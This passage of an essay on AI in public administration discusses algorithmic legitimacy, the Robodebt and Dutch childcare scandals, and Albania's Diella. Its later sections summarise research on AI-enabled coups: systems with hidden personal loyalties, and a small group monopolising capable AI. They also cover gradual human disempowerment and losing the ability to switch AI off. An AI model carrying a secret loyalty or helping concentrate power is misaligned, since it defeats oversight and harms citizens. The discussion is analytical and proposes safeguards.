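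That is a higher standard than oversight requires. The water board with its automated valves only had to judge the results, but someone a program accuses of tax evasion needs to know what counted against her. Making a complex regulator legitimate may therefore take far more explanation than keeping it under control.

Danaher doubts that human review would solve the problem. If the program is too complex to interpret, the reviewer can't understand it either. If only specialists can interpret it, everyone else has to trust the specialists, which brings back epistocracy. He also considers giving each citizen a personal AI adviser, but a citizen could follow its advice without understanding the decision any better. He thinks this loss is real, but he doesn't recommend dismantling these systems, because people have to weigh it against the benefits. The systems can help an understaffed tax office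 collect money for public services, and a carefully built one might be less biased than the tax officials.

Coglianese and Lehr are more optimistic in *Adjudicating by Algorithm, Regulating by Robot* (2017). They consider programs that decide individual claims and programs that choose which of many possible rules an agency adopts. They think that American law can accommodate both, and that such tools might even be essential for supervising automated business such as high-speed trading.

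Congress may delegate power to an agency only if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, a test that the Supreme Court kept in 2025. Coglianese and Lehr point out that a machine-learning program needs a goal stated in mathematical terms, which is more precise than most statutes. When courts decide whether a procedure is fair, they weigh the individual's interest, the risk of error and the cost to the government, so a program that lowers both errors and costs does well on that test. *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2018) argues that an agency can give reasons by explaining a program's purpose, design and basic functioning. Similarly, a food inspector can rely on a thermometer without explaining how it works.

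Human decisions are also a poor standard for judging machines. Around 2011, approval rates for disability claims among the fifteen busiest judges in one American social security office ranged from under 10 per cent to over 90 per cent. Claimants could see and speak to their judge, but the result depended heavily on which judge they got.

Coglianese and Lehr write that because a program's workings are hard to see, courts will often be unable to infer that officials intended to discriminate. This part of their case may trouble readers more than it reassures them, because it describes a protection for the agency that doesn't help someone the program has treated unfairly.

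A case from Houston suggests that a court may not accept a program just because it is accurate on average. The school district scored teachers with a private company's secret formula and could dismiss those with low scores. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go to trial, because they had no meaningful way to check their own scores. The district then settled. The case supports Danaher's view that people need to be able to challenge individual decisions, but also Coglianese and Lehr's view that existing law can deal with such programs.

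The political risk depends largely on who sets the machine's goal. Legislatures often leave goals vague because their members disagree. A law might require "reasonable" working hours for lorry drivers, but a program that sets the hours needs a figure for how much delay to freight is worth one life saved. Automation makes the politics more open if elected representatives choose that figure, but if an engineer chooses it, the most political part of the rule becomes a technical setting that few people see.

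Recent practice is moving away from the kind of program Coglianese and Lehr described. ProPublica reports that the American transportation department plans to write regulations with Google's Gemini, a language model, and that according to one of its staff it has already drafted an unpublished aviation rule this way. According to Engadget's *Trump admin reportedly plans to use AI to write federal regulations*, the department's top lawyer said it did not need perfect rules and wanted "good enough." A language model can write a plausible rule even if no official has stated precisely what the rule should achieve, so the argument from clear goals no longer applies. Officials still have to approve the rule and defend it in court, so the more immediate danger is that they will approve it carelessly.

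### Who answers for a wrong decision?

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much harm a machine can do while following its instructions exactly. From 2015 the government used tax records to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. The law based benefits on income in each fortnight, but the tax records mostly gave annual totals, so the program divided a year's income by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

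Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and truthfully reported no income while on benefits. Her average over the year is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the program infers that she hid A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights she was out of work. She then has to disprove the debt, perhaps with payslips from years ago. More computing power could not have corrected such results, because averaging merged her case with that of someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight, and the law treats the two differently.

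Staff had investigated about 20,000 such cases a year, while the automated scheme started up to 20,000 a week. A federal judge found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. In 2023, a royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal." Two mothers told the commission that their sons had killed themselves after receiving demands for payment.

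The program allowed averaging on a large scale and replaced the officer who would have asked an employer for the missing payslips. But most of the blame belongs to people. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging was unlawful unless parliament changed the law. The commission found that Scott Morrison, the responsible minister at the time, allowed the cabinet to be misled on this point, which he denies. When members of the benefits tribunal ruled against averaging in 2017, the department didn't appeal, which kept the question out of the tribunal's published decisions. The department continued averaging for two more years.

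The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved machine learning. From 2013, the tax authority used a model that scored applications for the risk of fraud or error and sent the highest-scoring ones to officials. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model treated non-Dutch nationality as a risk factor and that officials received no explanation of the scores. The Dutch data protection authority found the tax authority's use of nationality discriminatory and fined it €2.75 million.

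But the penalties came from the tax authority's reading of the law, not from the model. A family that received €9,000 in a year and couldn't prove it had paid the last €100 of its own share might have to repay all €9,000. The highest administrative court accepted this reading until 2019. Some of the worst cases also began without the model, when a team of investigators stopped payments to about 300 parents who used the same childcare agency. The parliamentary inquiry *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020) blamed ministers, the tax authority, parliament and the courts. The government resigned in January 2021, and the authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

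The Dutch model singled out the wrong families, while the Australian program did little more than carry out its instructions on a vast scale. In both countries the harm lasted because officials could not explain the decisions people complained about, or would not reverse them. Using a machine makes such failures easier, since everyone involved can point to someone else. The programmer followed the specification, the manager relied on the programmer, and the clerk saw only a score.

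The best reply is that officials also make cruel mistakes without machines, and automated mistakes are easier to trace. When a thousand clerks misread a law in different ways, there is no list of the people they harmed. Australia could use the same records that had produced the false debts to find most of the people it owed money. But this helps only after someone with authority admits the mistake, which took more than four years in Australia.

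### What powers does Albania's AI minister have?

In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that a software system named Diella would be a cabinet minister. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, Rama said it would manage and award all public tenders and make them "100%" free of corruption. The government gave no details of how people would oversee it.

A year later, Diella had no known role in awarding tenders. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) reports that it has no ministry, staff or budget. The head of the public procurement agency told journalists that the project was still in development and that officials had barely finished writing its technical specifications. The government's Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* says the economy minister aims to bring AI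 into procurement by the autumn of the following year. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* reports that Diella will not have sole charge of procurement.

Diella does the job of a chatbot, helping people use the government's website, which may be a useful service. 24-ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reproduces a video message that claims over 3 million interactions and help with more than 160,000 official documents since January 2025.

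Prosecutors have accused the heads of AKSHI, the agency that built and runs Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group. 24-ore's *OCCRP*, a summary of an investigation by a network of journalists, notes that no court has convicted them and that Diella's own development is not among the suspect tenders. ABC Color found no sign that anyone had used Diella itself for wrongdoing. The case still shows a weakness in the idea of an incorruptible machine, because an official who wants a particular firm to win can write requirements that only that firm meets. Software that compares the bids accurately will then choose that firm.

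Nobody has settled who would be responsible for Diella's decisions if it made any. ABC Color reports that the government never named a person who would be legally liable, and that the main opposition party has taken the question to the constitutional court. Rama has since moved closer to his critics. Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports that he told the United Nations that no machine has democratic legitimacy, and that every public decision needs a legal mandate, a human institution and a named person who can be called to answer. He has also announced a second system, Gjoni, for procurement. In Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created*, he says that, contrary to the original plan, anyone with concerns will be able to check the process by hand. If that happens, it would be a much better safeguard than the promise that a machine can't take bribes.

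### Could AI make dictatorship work better?

Albania's experiment has given little power to a machine or its owners, but a more capable system might give them a great deal. The historian Yuval Noah Harari made the best-known version of this argument in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018). He thinks democracies did better than dictatorships in the twentieth century partly because they spread information and decisions among many people, at a time when nobody could process all the information in one place. AI can process enormous amounts of information centrally, and it often improves with more data, so centralization could change from a dictatorship's main handicap into an advantage. In Bar-Yam's terms, a hierarchy is limited by what one person can handle, and AI might raise that limit.

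*Spirals of Delusion* (2022), by Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace, argues that bad feedback hurts autocrats more than a lack of computing power does. People who fear punishment hide what they think, and officials report success. A machine that learns from such data will repeat its errors with more apparent authority, and the ruler's decisions will then produce more data of the same kind.

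China's Great Leap Forward shows how much harm false reports can do. Local officials competed to report record crops, and the government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958, when the true figure was about 200 million. The state took grain based on the officials' reports, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed.

There is also direct evidence that censorship affects what machines learn. Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts (2021) trained the same kind of language software on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, and on the Chinese edition of Wikipedia. The software trained on Baidu Baike associated democracy more closely with words such as "chaos". If a ruler used it to gauge public opinion, the results might reflect his own propaganda instead.

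However, a ruler needs to make far fewer distinctions to stay in power than to govern well. A ruler who wants good hospitals has to know what patients in thousands of places need. A ruler who only wants to prevent a protest may just need to know who is organising it and where they are, and cameras can record that regardless of what people say in public. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman compared protests in China with local purchases of facial recognition systems. Local governments bought more of the technology after unrest, and the purchases reduced later unrest. Farrell, Newman and Wallace could therefore be right that AI won't correct a dictatorship's false beliefs, and Harari could still be right that it will help the dictatorship last.

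A democratic regulator that models society in detail has to collect much of the same data as an authoritarian one. *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* argues that such collection has become too comprehensive and inescapable for people to give it considered consent. In Xinjiang, where China has detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims, Human Rights Watch (2019) examined a police app that flagged people for using too much electricity or often leaving home by the back door. A grid operator might also want data on each household's electricity use, to predict demand. A new government could use data that an earlier one gathered for good reasons, and the new government would decide whether to delete it.

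Regulators can often avoid this by collecting less data. A statistical office, for example, can estimate unemployment by interviewing a sample of households. Courts can also set limits. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a Dutch system that linked records on matters such as housing, debts and benefits to look for possible fraud, because it intruded too far on private life and was too opaque to check. Sampling works for totals and averages, but it can't help a regulator that has to respond to each person differently, a kind of regulation that AI makes newly possible.

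AI could remove another limit on rulers, their need for other people's cooperation. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power, but elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI systems able to replace soldiers and officials would remove this check. They describe three routes to a coup. A head of state could demand systems loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into systems that governments later adopt. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, persuade and hack.

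Nobody has yet carried out such a coup, and the forecast depends on AI that can do most of what soldiers and officials do. But the coup wouldn't require the ruler to govern well or have accurate data, so the objections to Harari don't apply. The strongest reply, which Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar largely make themselves, is that a machine, unlike a frightened conscript, could be built to refuse illegal orders from anyone. They want companies and governments to adopt rules requiring this, test systems for secret loyalties, and share access to powerful systems among several institutions. Using several systems would help less if they came from one source, because they could all have the same hidden loyalty, just as they could share errors.

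### Could a society switch its machines off?

In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in Wired magazine. He quoted an argument by Theodore Kaczynski, who had killed three people with homemade bombs. Joy was appalled by Kaczynski but found his argument hard to dismiss. Kaczynski argued that people would let machines make more decisions because the results would be better, until the decisions that keep society running became too complex for people to make sensibly. People would then be so dependent on the machines that "turning them off would amount to suicide." This could happen without anyone deliberately handing over power or any machine seizing it. Joy proposed giving up research into the most dangerous technologies.

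This warning rests on the same argument as the case for machine regulators. A whole society would be overseeing its regulators without any alternative to switch to, so anyone who accepts the case has to take the warning seriously.

But dependence alone doesn't put a machine in control. Cities can't survive long without electricity, yet the power grid doesn't govern them, because people decide what it is for and can replace any part of it. People also keep more control when they can switch to another machine. A tax office that can move its records to a rival supplier's system in a month has much more control than one whose only supplier owns both the software and the data.

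People can also keep a way to manage without the machine. In December 2015 hackers took over the controls of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and closed the switches by hand, and power was back within about six hours. They could do this because the switches still worked manually and the companies still employed people who knew how to use them.

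Keeping the ability to work without an AI system costs money every year. Suppose a benefits agency has 1,000 caseworkers who each settle ten claims a day, and it replaces 900 of them with an AI system. If it later switches the system off, the remaining 100 can settle only 1,000 of the 10,000 daily claims. After 20 working days, 180,000 claims are waiting. While it recruited, the agency could pay existing claimants the same amount as last month, which takes hardly any staff, but people who had just lost their jobs would get nothing. This fallback is enough for a short interruption, but not if the agency has to work without the system for years.

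*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, extends the argument from regulation to society as a whole. The paper argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI can fill these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people, even if each AI system does what its owner asks. Changes in one area can also speed up changes in another. A company that earns its profits with few employees can use the money to lobby for laws that suit it, and a government that taxes such companies has less reason to listen to voters.

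People can lose control without any machine ending up in charge. Chin and colleagues likewise hold that sufficient disruption to what people rely on is enough to cause this. The danger is broader than the one Kaczynski describes, and harder to detect, because no one ever tries an off switch and finds that it doesn't work.

Oil states offer a partial test of what happens when a government depends less on its citizens' work, because they can live on oil revenue instead of taxing that work. Michael Ross (2001) compared 113 countries and found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed individual countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. If the comparison holds, strong institutions may survive a fall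 in the state's need for workers. The comparison is limited, though, because oil states still need people to serve as police officers and soldiers.

Pensioners are another counterexample. Most of them neither work nor fight, yet democracies spend heavily on them because they vote. But their votes count only as long as officials and soldiers respect elections, and nearly all officials and soldiers have parents and pensions of their own. If machines took over those jobs as well, the vote would have to protect everyone without officials and soldiers who had a personal stake in upholding it.

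Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research replied more directly in an online discussion of the paper. He doubts that things would go so wrong if companies could make AI systems that reliably and cheaply did what their users wanted, because people could then ask their own systems whether a policy would weaken them and how to resist it. Kulveit answered in a later essay that such replies resemble a shell game, in which the hard part of the problem keeps moving. For example, someone who worries about wages hears that the state will share out the wealth, while someone who worries about the state hears that citizens will use their economic power to keep it in check.

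Greenblatt's reply works best for people who still own property or have votes that count, because good advice is of little use to someone who can't act on it. His condition is also hard to meet, because it is hard to verify what an AI system will do. Kulveit and colleagues, for their part, describe a mechanism without estimating how strong it is or how quickly it would work. According to Chin and colleagues, Kulveit's group also proposes remedies, including measuring how much influence people have lost and strengthening the influence they still have. A government could start with figures it already collects, such as the share of its revenue from wage taxes.
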